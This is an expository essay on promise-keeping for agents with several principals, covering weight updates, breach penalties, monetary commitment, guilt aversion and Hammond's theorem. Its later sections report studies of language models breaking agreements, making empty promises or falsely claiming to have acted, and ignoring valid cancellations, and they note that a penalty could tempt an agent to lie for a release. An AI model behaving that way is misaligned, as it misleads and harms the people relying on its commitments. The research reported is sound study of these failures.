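An agent whose principals differ in both forecasts and patience can apply both rules at once. It multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor and by the probability that principal gave to the observed event. The plan the principals chose at the start already weighted their future utilities by these numbers, so updating the weights this way keeps the agent following that plan.

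Pitis raises the possibility of avoiding the problem by finding an objectively correct discount factor and using it for everybody, so that the weights could stay fixed. But some parties would have to accept an agent that discounts the future differently than they do, and an impatient party might be better off with no agreement.

### Who controls the later periods

An agent that follows this rule carries out the first period's plan forever, which Pitis calls a "first period dictatorship". After ten periods, play has 1/357 of work's weight, even if the person enjoys it as much as ever. The result is more worrying if each period stands for a new generation, because the first generation then controls what the agent does for all its descendants.

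Giving every generation some weight doesn't fully solve the problem. If there are infinitely many generations and their utilities are bounded, the weights must shrink fast enough to keep the total finite, so some finite group of early generations has enough weight to decide the outcome. Alternatively, the agent could choose the single unchanging policy that does best for the average period. In the example, the agent would work forever, for a value of 3.00. But playing once at the start would give the first generation 3.20 without making any later generation worse off.

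Control by the first period is part of what Alice and Bob want. Bob would have less reason to sign if Alice could reopen the original terms later. That control is harder to defend when the agent outlives the people who signed, or when both parties come to regret the same term.

Pitis offers two compromises. The simpler is N-step commitment, in which the agent resets the weights to their starting values every N periods. The first planner loses little because it discounts the distant future almost to nothing. Playing once and then working for thirty periods gives it 3.09, which is already more than it would get from working forever, regardless of what the agent does afterwards. But each reset makes play attractive again, so the agent plays once every N periods.

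Historical discounting instead moves the weights back gradually:

new weight = η × carried weight + (1 − η) × fresh weight.

The carried weight is the old weight multiplied by the ratio of the party's discount factor to the agent's. The fresh weight is what the party would have if everybody started again now. The number η ranges from 0, where the agent starts afresh in every period, to 1, where the original plan lasts forever.

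Suppose η is 0.95 and the agent's own discount factor is 0.9. Work's weight then stays at 1, while play's falls from 1 to 0.58 after one period and eventually settles at about 0.11. The agent prefers playing to working only while play's weight is above 0.6, so it plays once and then works, as the first planner wanted. But play keeps some influence instead of losing practically all of it.

Pitis also considers what happens if tastes change. Over the first ten periods, the person gradually stops caring about constant play and comes to value an occasional break. The last column of this table gives the value of the agent's behaviour by the first planner's standards:

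| η | What the agent does | Value to the first planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

At 0.98 the first planner loses only 0.002, and the later planners eventually get the breaks they want.

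This compromise works better for changing tastes than for bets. Suppose Alice has won the bet on the colour of the cake, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the robot applies historical discounting with an η of 0.9. If the parties are equally patient, the weights drift back towards 0.5 each. After nine periods, Alice's weight is less than twice Bob's, so a robot that still hasn't delivered the cake will cut it in half. Bob would therefore have a reason to delay delivery.

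### Parties who can walk away

A losing party may be able to take its resources and leave. To prevent this, the agent can raise that party's weight just enough to make staying worthwhile. Economists worked out this rule for people who share risks without a court to enforce their promises.

Suppose a whole cake arrives every week, at Alice's door or Bob's with equal probability. A share x is again worth √x, and each of them values every week half as much as the week before. If they halved each cake, both would get about 0.71 every week. But when the cake arrives at Alice's door, she can keep all of it and end the arrangement. Leaving is worth 1.5 to her: 1 this week and 0.5 for all later weeks on her own. Staying and halving the cakes is worth about 1.41, with 0.71 this week and 0.71 for all later weeks, so she leaves. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1993)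 uses these numbers to show that equal sharing may be impossible to sustain.

They can still share unequally, with whoever receives the cake keeping 0.64 of it. That share is worth 0.8 now, and the later weeks are worth 0.7 in total, because each gives an even chance of 0.8 or 0.6. The sum is exactly 1.5, so the recipient is just willing to stay. Before each delivery, each expects 0.7, nearly as much as from equal sharing and well above the 0.5 they would expect alone. If they valued each week at least 0.59 times as much as the week before, they could split every cake equally.

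Marcet and Marimon (1994), in *Recursive Contracts*, describe such arrangements through the weights of a planner who acts for everybody. The rule is

new weight = old weight + μ,

where μ is zero unless the party would otherwise leave. When the party is tempted, μ is the Lagrange multiplier on the condition that it stays, which measures how much the planner would gain if the party demanded slightly less. To give Alice 0.64 of the cake, the planner needs to weight her 4 to 3 over Bob. If both start at 1 and the first cake arrives at her door, her weight therefore rises by 1/3, to 4/3. If the next cake also comes to her, nothing changes. If it comes to Bob, his weight has to rise to 16/9, which is 4/3 of hers. No weight ever falls, but a party loses influence when the other's weight rises.

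In this example the latest delivery determines the shares, so earlier weeks make no difference. Earlier weeks matter when there are also weeks in which nobody is tempted to leave. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) shows that each situation has a range of weight ratios at which both parties stay. If last period's ratio lies within the current range, the efficient arrangement keeps it. Otherwise the ratio moves to the nearest end of the range.

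In one of their examples, two households, Alice and Bob, each have a 10 per cent chance of losing half their income in any year. Each household's utility is the logarithm of its consumption, so the ratio of their consumption equals the ratio of their weights. Normal income is 100 and the discount factor is 0.95. If Alice has the first bad year, full insurance would give each household 75, but Bob would rather leave the agreement than pay that much. His weight has to rise by about 4 per cent, so that he keeps 76.5 and she gets 73.5. In the normal years that follow, neither wants to leave and the ratio stays the same, which gives Bob 102 and Alice 98. This lasts until Bob alone has a bad year, when their positions reverse.

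The arrangement therefore resembles a loan, with Alice repaying 2 a year for the help she received. But the parties disregard the loan as soon as Bob needs help, however much she still seems to owe. If the discount factor were above 0.965, they would eventually reach full insurance, and if it were below 0.855, they couldn't insure each other at all.

Ligon and colleagues tested the model on records of income and spending from three villages in southern India. It fitted the data better than a model of full insurance or one in which people ignored past transfers. It explained how a household's spending responded over time to changes in its income, but not how spending was distributed across households, because wealthier households spent less than it predicted. The villagers had no merged agent to maintain their weights, so the evidence suggests people can sustain something like this rule by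 themselves.

Kocherlakota showed that if the parties are patient enough for some full insurance arrangement to last, every efficient arrangement eventually becomes a full insurance arrangement. If they aren't that patient, the effect of the starting terms fades. In the distant future, a party that negotiated a large initial share has the same prospects as one that negotiated a small share, because the terms by then depend on the history of who was tempted to leave.

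Raising weights in this way keeps parties together by reducing what the arrangement requires of them. It doesn't hold Bob to a result he would rather escape, and it can't help when the only thing to divide is a single indivisible cake. The agent would have to give Bob something worth 0.3 to stop him from fighting after he loses the toss, but it has nothing left to give.

Marcet and Marimon's method can also fail where the frontier is straight, as with the indivisible cake, because the weights alone can't record which division the planner promised. In *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, Cole and Kubler point out that the method applies only when the frontier is strictly curved, and they show how to extend it.

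Where the method works, it describes precisely what it means to break a promise. The additions to the weights start at zero, because the planner hasn't promised anything yet. Later they summarise the promises the planner has made to keep people from leaving. A planner who could ignore the past would reset them to zero. Marcet and Marimon interpret time inconsistency as the temptation to do this, and full commitment as letting the additions evolve as planned.

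### Central banks and past promises

Central banks face a similar temptation. Firms set prices partly according to the inflation they expect, so a central bank can reduce inflation this year by promising to be strict next year. By then, the promise has had its effect, and the bank would rather not be strict.

A two-year example shows what is at stake. Suppose a rise in oil prices adds 1 percentage point to inflation this year. Let π be inflation and x be output, both measured as differences from the bank's targets, with subscripts for the year. If firms correctly foresee next year's inflation, then

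π₁ = π₂ + x₁ + 1 and π₂ = x₂.

The bank wants to minimise its total loss, π₁² + x₁² + π₂² + x₂². It can decide afresh each year, which economists call discretion, or it can make a promise and keep it:

| | π₁ | x₁ | π₂ and x₂ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Promise kept** | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.40 |

Promising a mild slump next year reduces the total loss by a fifth. But next year the bank could avoid the slump, and keeping its word would add 0.08 to its loss. Firms that foresee this won't believe the promise, so the bank's loss remains 0.50.

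One solution is to give the bank a loss function that carries a term for the promise. After an oil shock of this size, the bank's mandate could add 0.8π₂ to the following year's loss, so that the bank minimises

π₂² + x₂² + 0.8π₂.

The bank's best choice is now −0.2, as promised. Since firms can predict this, the bank's best choice for output this year is −0.4, and the original measure of loss falls to 0.40. The bank still decides afresh each year, but with an objective that depends on the past. The 0.8 is the harm that each extra point of inflation expected for next year would do this year. Without the oil shock, the bank would have had no reason to make a promise, and the extra term would be zero.

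Economists have also proposed giving the bank an objective that penalizes changes in its own interest rate, even though society has no direct reason to avoid them. The bank's next decision then depends on its last one. It tends to make small changes and keep them in place, which can move long-term interest rates more than a brief change would.

This leaves open what a bank should do in its first year, when it has no promises to keep. Under an optimal plan, the bank takes advantage of that freedom, but every year afterward it has a reason to abandon the plan and start over. *What Is the Proper Perspective for Monetary Policy Optimality?* therefore describes such a plan as strategically incoherent. Discretion avoids the incoherence but performs worse. Woodford (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Stabilization Policy*, discusses an alternative called the timeless perspective, in which the bank acts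 from the start as if keeping a commitment it would have wanted to make long ago.

Garrabrant's couple reason in a similar way when they move to Atlanta without ever having agreed to. In both cases, someone has to work out which promise the parties would have made, and the answer may not be obvious. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* presents alternative timeless policies that may do better than Woodford's, so two central banks could both honour imaginary past commitments and still disagree about what those commitments require.

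## A built-in cost for breaking promises

The central bank in the two-year example keeps its promise because its mandate carries an extra term. A similar term can hold an agent to an ordinary agreement. The agent keeps whatever values it had, but loses a fixed amount K if it breaks a promise. If v(h) is the ordinary value of a history h, then

u(h) = v(h) − K if h contains a breach, and u(h) = v(h) if it doesn't.

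Alice and Bob can use this without merging, by each sending a separate agent to the toss. If Bob's agent loses, it still wants the cake for Bob. Complying is then worth 0 to it and fighting is worth 0.3 − K, so it complies if K is above 0.3. In general, an agent keeps a promise if it is able to and would gain less than K by breaking it.

The threshold is the same before the toss. If Alice's agent will comply when it loses, Bob's agent expects 0.5 from planning to comply and 0.65 − 0.5K from planning to fight. If Alice's agent will fight, the figures are 0.15 and 0.3 − 0.5K. With K at 0.4, complying is better in both cases, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears when both agents have the cost. If only Bob's agent has it, Bob expects 0.15, half what he would get with no agreement, so he should sign only if he has good reason to think Alice's agent has the cost too.

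### How large the cost should be

A K of 0.4 can fail when the stakes change. If Bob runs short of food and the cake becomes worth 2 to him, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and his agent fights. A small K is a penalty that the agent will accept whenever it gains more by breaking the promise. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) reports a language model reasoning about a penalty of this kind in a simulated catering business. The model, Claude Opus 5, delivered meals as agreed until the customer's remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then stopped because it judged that losing the payments was cheaper than cooking the meals.

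The obvious response is to make K enormous. But the agent then has to worry about accidents. Suppose K is 1,000,000 and there is one chance in 100,000 that the cake gets lost on its way to Alice. The expected loss is 10, so the agent would spend the value of up to ten cakes on making sure that one cake arrives. If K were infinite, the agent would rank plans by their probability of breach and consider nothing else unless two plans tied. (It would also violate the continuity axiom.)

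Sajja and Zimmermann avoid this in their model of a reliable contractor by using a constraint instead of a cost. Their contractor picks the plan with the highest utility among those that satisfy the contract with a probability of at least 95 per cent. It won't take extreme precautions, such as hiring an armoured van to deliver a cake, but it also has no reason to do better than 95 per cent. Even if it could always comply, it might do best by breaking the contract in the 5 per cent of cases where that gains it the most utility.

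K could instead equal the harm that the breach does. If Bob's agent fights, Alice's prospects fall from 1 to 0.3, so K would be 0.7. The agent would then comply when the cake is worth 2 to Bob, since 0.6 is less than 0.7, but fight if he were starving and it were worth 5. Some economists defend damages, the usual legal remedy for broken contracts, on these grounds: a party that has to pay for the other's loss will break the contract only when it gains more than the other loses. Unlike damages, however, K gives the victim nothing and only lowers the agent's utility. The builders would also have to compare Alice's utility with Bob's, and the agent would have to estimate the harm and might conclude that a breach nobody notices does none.

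### Releases, impossible promises and conflicts

If Bob is starving, his agent can ask Alice to release it from the promise. Suppose the cake is worth 5 to Bob and 1 to Alice. He could offer her something worth 2 to each of them, and both would gain. This makes a large K less of a problem, provided that Alice is available and doesn't demand far too much in return.

The objective then has to treat failing to perform as a breach only if the promise is still in force. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that three kinds of people can release an agent from a promise: the recipient, anyone the recipient has named to decide, and anyone the operator's policy authorises. A manager can't release the agent merely by outranking the recipient.

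One study tested six language models as assistants in a scripted company chat. In a typical case, the assistant promises a colleague to book a room once the agenda is final, and then somebody tells it not to bother. With no stated policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69 per cent of runs after the colleague who had asked for it cancelled. Some larger models made the opposite mistake. When a different colleague of equal rank cancelled, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise in 83 per cent of runs and Qwen3.8-27B in 89 per cent.

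In the transcripts, Qwen3.5-9B acknowledges the cancellation and then books the room a few turns later. A higher K would not fix this, because a history-dependent objective helps only an agent that keeps track of the history. When Wei and colleagues had five of the models keep a ledger of their commitments, four stopped carrying out promises they had been validly released from. A large K would also give an agent a reason to lie or pester to get a release, since a release can save it as much as K. The builders would need to make releases obtained that way invalid.

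Some promises are impossible to keep from the start. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) calls a promise empty if the agent has no way of carrying it out at the agreed time. The agent may lack the means, as when a chatbot with no email tool promises to email a summary. It may not be running then, or it may have promised something that only a third party can do. Once an agent has made such a promise, it loses K whatever it does, so K no longer guides its behaviour. K can help only beforehand, by discouraging the agent from making the promise.

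That requires the agent to know what it can do. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." With no tools and no information about their own limits, four open-weight models made empty promises, or falsely reported that they had already acted, in 45.9 per cent of their responses. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 per cent. Telling the open-weight models that they couldn't act between messages cut their failures nearly in half. Ignorance of their limits explains much of the problem, though the models often made empty promises even after being told.

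Conflicting promises show a flaw in the formula at the start of this section. It subtracts K once if the history contains any breach, so an agent that has broken one promise, even by accident, loses no more utility by breaking all the others. The builders should subtract a separate amount for each broken promise. An agent that has promised the same cake to both Alice and Carol will then break whichever promise lowers its utility less to break, and keep the other.

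Even so, the agent may create such conflicts on purpose. If Carol pays a deposit worth 0.5 for a cake that the agent already owes to Alice, and K is 0.4, the agent gains 0.1 by taking the deposit and breaking one of the promises. To prevent this, K has to exceed what the agent can get for making a promise it can't keep, as well as what it could gain by breaking a promise it can keep.

### Reasons not to promise

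An agent that loses K for every breach also has a reason to promise less. Suppose Bob's agent intends to comply but has a probability q of ending up in breach anyway. Signing the agreement to toss is then worth 0.5 − qK, compared with 0.3 for fighting, so the agent signs only if K is below 0.2/q. But K must also be above 0.3, or the agent won't comply after losing. Some K meets both conditions only if q is below two thirds. If q is 1 per cent, for example, any K between 0.3 and 20 does.

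The penalty of a million that would make Bob's agent careful with the cake would therefore also stop it from signing the agreement, unless its chance of an accident was below one in five million. Such an agent would turn down agreements that are good for both sides, or promise only to do its best. Excusing accidents would solve this, but the agent would then have a reason to make itself unable to keep its promise, for instance by losing the key to the cake tin.

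### Guilt or keeping one's word

Economists have two main theories of why people keep promises that cost them money, and each suggests a different form for the penalty. In the theory of guilt aversion, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Martin Dufwenberg set out for games in general in 2007, people dislike letting others down, and their guilt rises with the gap between what the other person expected to receive and what that person got. In the other theory, people dislike the act of breaking their word, which suggests a penalty closer to a fixed K.

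In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested guilt aversion with a two-player game. Player A can choose Out, which gives each player $5, or In, which lets player B decide. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 unless it shows a one, which averages $10 for A.

Let τ be B's estimate of how likely A thought it was that B would roll. If B doesn't roll, B believes that A gets 10τ less than A expected. B therefore rolls if

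14 − γ × 10τ < 10,

where γ measures B's sensitivity to guilt. If γ is 0.5, B rolls only if τ is above 0.8. By contrast, a B with a fixed cost of breaking promises rolls after promising to if K is above 4, whatever A expected.

Letting B send A a written message before the game raised the share of Bs who rolled from 44 to 67 per cent. In a version where Out paid each player $7, it raised the share from 25 to 49 per cent. Messages from A to B had no such effect. Across both versions with messages from B, 79 per cent of the Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise. This gap probably overstates the effect of promising, because people who already meant to roll may have been more likely to promise.

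Bs who rolled also thought that As had trusted them more, as guilt aversion predicts. But the belief may not have caused the behaviour, since Bs who planned to roll for some other reason could have assumed that As would expect it. Bs who had promised also differed much less from other Bs in their beliefs than in their behaviour. On average, they thought that As put the chance of rolling at 63 per cent, against 55 per cent for Bs who hadn't promised.

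*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeats the experiment under a double-blind procedure to test whether people kept their promises because of what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg, 2008) separates the effect of promises from that of expectations. In each round, 192 students in Jena exchanged messages in pairs before learning which of the two would decide whether to roll. Most promised to roll if chosen. Half of the deciders then got a new partner, who in most cases had received a promise from somebody else. Deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier messages, but partners didn't know whether they had been switched. A partner who had received a promise therefore had the same reason to expect a roll in either case. If deciders cared only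 about expectations, the switch should not have affected whether they rolled.

| | Chose to roll | Decider's estimate of partner's trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promised, new partner with a promise from somebody else | 54% | 0.76 |
| Made no promise, same partner | 52% | 0.60 |

The switch cut the share of deciders who rolled by 19 percentage points, while the small difference in beliefs was not statistically significant. Deciders who had made a promise to one person treated a different person much as if they had made no promise. This is good evidence that people care about keeping their word to the person they gave it to.

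Later experiments support this but suggest it isn't the whole explanation. In one trust game, some messages never reached the other player, so they couldn't have raised expectations. Among players whose messages weren't delivered, 39 per cent of those who had promised to cooperate did so, compared with 11 per cent of those who hadn't. Other experimenters changed what recipients could expect without changing the promise, and found that expectations matter too. People also keep promises more often when the other player gave up more to trust them, which resembles a penalty tied to harm.

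A penalty based on guilt has a weakness that a fixed penalty K lacks. Bob's agent could reduce its guilt by persuading Alice in advance that it would probably cheat. If Alice is a cynic who expects nothing, the agent feels no guilt about breaking the promise. Charness and Dufwenberg count a similar feature in favour of guilt aversion as a theory of human behaviour, since it explains why poker players can bluff without guilt. An agent with a fixed K would need a definition of a promise that excludes bluffs.

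### Why a conscience can pay

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that guilt about breaking promises can make a person richer if other people can detect it. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, if A can see that guilt would stop B from breaking a promise for an extra $4, A chooses In and B earns $10. If A can see that it wouldn't, A chooses Out and B earns $5. Unlike a reputation, detectable guilt works even between strangers who will never meet again.

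B would do even better by faking a conscience and taking $14, so Frank's argument depends on a conscience being hard to fake. He thought it was, because people can't fully control how their emotions show in their faces and voices.

Detection doesn't have to be free. Suppose A can pay $0.50 to find out for certain whether B has a conscience, and let h be the share of Bs who do. Trusting everybody gives A an average of 10h. Checking first, and choosing Out when B has no conscience, gives 10h + 5(1 − h) − 0.5. Checking is better when h is below 90 per cent, and Bs with a conscience then earn more than Bs without one. Above 90 per cent, As trust everybody without checking, so Bs without a conscience earn $14. If the more profitable type spreads, the population settles at about 90 per cent with a conscience. Frank likewise expected honest people and cheats to coexist.

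By this argument, Bob has a reason to want an agent with a penalty K for breaking promises, even though K can only reduce the agent's utility once the agreement is in place. But the agent gains little from K if nobody can see it. Artificial agents don't have involuntary signals like blushing, so Alice would have to examine how Bob's agent works to check for K.

### Whether language models keep agreements

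Experimenters have recently begun to test whether language models keep their promises. They have used general-purpose models without an explicit K, so the results mainly show how models behave without one.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games, such as sharing a fishing lake or splitting a restaurant bill. They told each model what it and the other players had announced, then asked what it would do. On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could profit by breaking its word, it did so in 72.9 per cent of cases where this did the group no harm and 38.4 per cent of cases where it did harm the group. But the models hadn't chosen these announcements, and they were told to maximise their payout.

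In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models make their own announcements in groups of five that played the same six games for ten rounds. When all five players were the same model, the rate of broken announcements varied widely between games, from 0 to 61.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.3 to 96.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

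In Diplomacy, a board game about making and betraying alliances, players make promises as they negotiate. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. The models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises to support another player's units, but only 10 to 30 per cent of their promises to stay out of the way. These figures are rough because another language model identified the promises and judged whether the player had kept them, and it counted failures to act as breaches.

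The catering simulation comes closest to a commercial agreement. Sajja and Zimmermann gave three models 180 ready-made contracts to carry out over eleven simulated weeks, with a partner that complied as long as the model did. The share of games in which the model broke the contract first ranged from 16 per cent (Gemini 3.6 Flash as supplier) to 90 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol as customer). GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the goods. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones. When the prompt included an instruction not to break the contract first, or a statement that the models would deal with the same partner again, the rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent.

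None of these rates supports an estimate of K. Sajja and Zimmermann's main prompts also told the models to maximise utility, and that utility had no term for breach, so a model that withheld the last payment was pursuing the objective in its prompt. The large drop after a change of wording shows that instructions can improve behaviour, but not that the models would keep their word under different instructions.

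Differences between games don't prove that a model lacks a stable objective either, because an agent with a fixed K would also break more promises in games where doing so yields a higher payoff. But some of the behaviour in the repeated games is harder to reconcile with a fixed K. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents mostly announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. This was good for the group, but an agent with any built-in cost for breaking its word could have avoided that cost by announcing the cheap dish. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of that game and only 6 per cent in the second, although the payoffs hadn't changed.

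A better test would keep the promise the same and gradually raise the gain from breaking it. An agent with a fixed cost K should keep its word until the gain passes a certain threshold. If the cost is a stable part of its objective, that threshold should stay the same when the experimenters change the story, the partner or the wording of the instructions.

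## Consistency over time

A merged agent with an event-conditional objective is dynamically consistent: after the toss, it does with the cake what it planned to do before.

A dynamically consistent agent may fail to do what the parties want if their preferences change. Suppose the cake contains nuts, and Alice develops a nut allergy after winning the toss, so she now wants Bob to have the cake. If the builders wrote the objective as "after heads, 1 if Alice gets the cake", the agent still brings her the cake.

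An agent can keep following its plan even when the parties would no longer sign the same deal. Suppose Bob takes boxing lessons in the week before the toss and would now expect 0.6 from a fight. He wants the cake as much as before, and the agent still follows its plan, but he would no longer accept a fair coin. After the toss, the loser would always refuse to sign again, so a refusal at that stage doesn't mean the deal was bad.

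Sometimes people want to be held to their earlier wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever a contribution falls due, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. The saver might want an agent that makes each contribution despite the saver's wishes at the time. Holding people to their earlier wishes is harder to justify when both parties to an agreement have permanently changed their minds, as under the "first period dictatorship" that worried Pitis.

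Most of the theoretical dispute is about the agent's own plan. A well-known theorem seems to show that only an expected-utility maximiser can always follow its plans while basing each choice on what can still happen.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond published the theorem in 1988. It concerns decision trees, which are branching diagrams of choices and chance events with outcomes at the tips. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, show that the core of the argument needs only two trees. In the short tree, the agent chooses between A and B. The long tree starts with a chance event, after which the agent chooses between A and B with probability p and otherwise gets C.

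The argument needs three principles, which Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, set out separately:

- **Consequentialism:** a choice depends only on what can still happen, and not on branches already closed.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start.
- **Reduction:** the agent ranks plans as it would rank single lotteries with the same outcomes and probabilities.

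Suppose the agent chooses A in the short tree.

1. If it reaches the choice in the long tree, it has the same options ahead of it. By consequentialism, it chooses A there too.
2. By dynamic consistency, it must have planned this. At the start, it therefore ranked "A if I get to choose" at least as high as "B if I get to choose".
3. By reduction, it ranks the lottery pA + (1 − p)C at least as high as pB + (1 − p)C.

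This is the independence axiom. An agent that violates the axiom must therefore give up at least one of the three principles.

According to the summary in Grilo (2026), Hammond used the labels differently in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. There, "consistency" means that the agent treats the rest of a tree as it would treat the same tree on its own, which later writers call consequentialism. "Consequentialism" means that only the achievable consequences matter, however the tree is shaped. Anything that should affect the decision, such as regret or even the process of deciding, has to go into the description of the consequences.

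That requirement determines how the theorem applies to the agent with the cake. If "Alice gets the cake" is a complete description, the agent faces the same choice after heads as after tails and chooses differently, so it violates consequentialism. If the description includes how the coin landed, the agent faces two different choices and satisfies all three principles.

Hammond's later work explicitly allows for this. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) asks which preferences let an agent avoid foreseeable mistakes in every finite decision tree. These include the preferences of any agent that maximises a sum of values v(s, y), where s is the state and y the outcome. The objective for the cake has this form once each value is multiplied by the probability of its side of the coin. So the theorem doesn't count against an event-conditional objective,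 but it is a problem for Garrabrant's couple, who rank plans by the product of their expected utilities.

### Three ways to break the argument

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, but they prefer Atlanta as the fallback when Bob will probably get the job in California. They could handle this conflict in three ways:

| How they choose | Plan for the fallback | If no offer comes | Principle they give up |
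|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Atlanta | Boston | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated choice | Boston | Boston | Reduction |
| Resolute or updateless choice | Atlanta | Atlanta | Consequentialism |

A myopic couple plan on Atlanta, hear the bad news, apply the product rule again and move to Boston. A sophisticated couple foresee this later choice and take it as given, so they don't plan on Atlanta. They do what they planned, but they like that plan less as a whole than the Atlanta plan. With the illustrative utilities used earlier, the loss falls on Alice, whose expected utility drops from 0.38 to 0.30. She would gain if someone else could force the couple to go to Atlanta.

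A resolute couple pick the best plan for the whole decision tree and stick to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Garrabrant's own answer, updateless choice, leads to the same city.

A merged agent with the fixed weights worked out earlier doesn't need any of these escapes, because it never violates independence. It scores Atlanta above Boston even when California was never possible.

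### The mother who refuses a second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends giving up consequentialism. He uses the story of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. Benjamin loses the toss, points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and demands another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance.

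If the mother considered only what could still happen, Benjamin would be right, and she would have to keep tossing, like the merged agent that kept reapplying the product rule. Machina replies that a risk somebody has borne still matters after it is over. In a passage that Gul and Lantto quote, he describes such a risk as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than gone in the sense of having become irrelevant.

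Gul and Lantto find this persuasive as a criticism of full consequentialism, but they propose a weaker version. If an agent judged some lottery best at the start and later faces a choice that includes it and no new options, the agent should still be willing to choose it, because it has neither lost nor gained from what has happened since. The mother fails even this test, because she thought a fair toss best at the start but turns down a second toss that would offer the same lottery.

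They also ask whether an agent can work out its plan one branch at a time. Suppose two plans for getting to work are equally good: drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. If the branches are independent, driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good. The mother's plans don't combine this way. She likes "Abigail on heads, Benjamin on tails" as much as the reverse, but combining the heads half of the first plan with the tails half of the second gives Abigail the treat either way, which she likes less. So she can't decide what to do on heads without considering what she would do on tails. An event-conditional agent can decide each branch separately, which makes its behaviour easier to compute and check.

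Gul and Lantto prove that, under standard assumptions, both requirements are equivalent to a condition called betweenness, which says that an agent indifferent between two lotteries must also be indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. A preference for fair tosses violates betweenness. They suggest that cases like the mother's involve fairness and indivisible prizes, and so may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. That may be reasonable for investors, but a merged agent with one cake faces the same kind of case as the mother.

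### Diamond's example, played out over time

The mother's refusal seems sensible, but we still need a reason why a past chance should count. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a chance of getting something is valuable in itself, and that raising a small chance adds more value than raising a large one by the same amount. In Diamond's example, a planner either gives a benefit to one person or tosses a coin between two, and this view favours the toss. If a chance p were worth √p, giving two people half a chance each would be worth about 1.41 in total, while giving one person a certainty would be worth 1.

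To see what happens over time, Bradley and Stefánsson add a third person, R. The planner can give a good to R, or toss a coin to decide between B and G. Tossing reduces what the winner receives from 1 to 1 − ε, where ε is small, so the result is slightly worse than giving the good to R however the coin lands. A planner who cares enough about equal chances will toss anyway.

Suppose the coin lands heads, so that B should get the good. The planner can still give it to R, who would receive the full amount. If the coin can no longer make anything fairer once it has landed, the planner should avoid the loss from giving the good to B. A myopic planner would therefore toss the coin and then give the good to R, while a sophisticated planner would foresee this and not bother tossing. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conclusion is too pessimistic, since people use coins to treat each other fairly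 all the time.

They answer that the toss benefits B and G by giving each a chance, and part of that benefit remains however the coin lands. If the planner gives the good to R after all, it destroys the benefit, because B and G then never really had a chance. Giving the good to B is therefore the best choice even after the toss. The planner can foresee this, so it can toss the coin knowing that it will respect the result without ever acting against its own preferences.

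The planner's choice violates consequentialism if outcomes list only who has the good, because the choice depends on a past benefit. If outcomes also include the chances people had, the choice satisfies consequentialism, at least formally, but the planner must then describe outcomes the same way when making the decision all at once, or reduction fails.

The argument also explains why the mother shouldn't toss again. If she repeats the toss only when Benjamin loses, he wins half the time on the first toss and a further quarter of the time on the second. That gives him a 3/4 chance and Abigail 1/4, which is no longer fair.

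The argument has a gap, though. Bradley and Stefánsson compare only plans that treat heads and tails alike. The planner could instead give the good to R on heads and to G on tails. This also gives two people half a chance each, and it avoids the cost whenever R wins. A planner who cared only about spreading chances would prefer this plan, and B would get nothing. So something else has to protect B after heads. One possibility, which Bradley and Stefánsson mention when they discuss second tosses, is that B owns the good once the coin has landed. For Alice and Bob, the agreement can provide this protection, because it specifies which people the coin is dividing the chances between.

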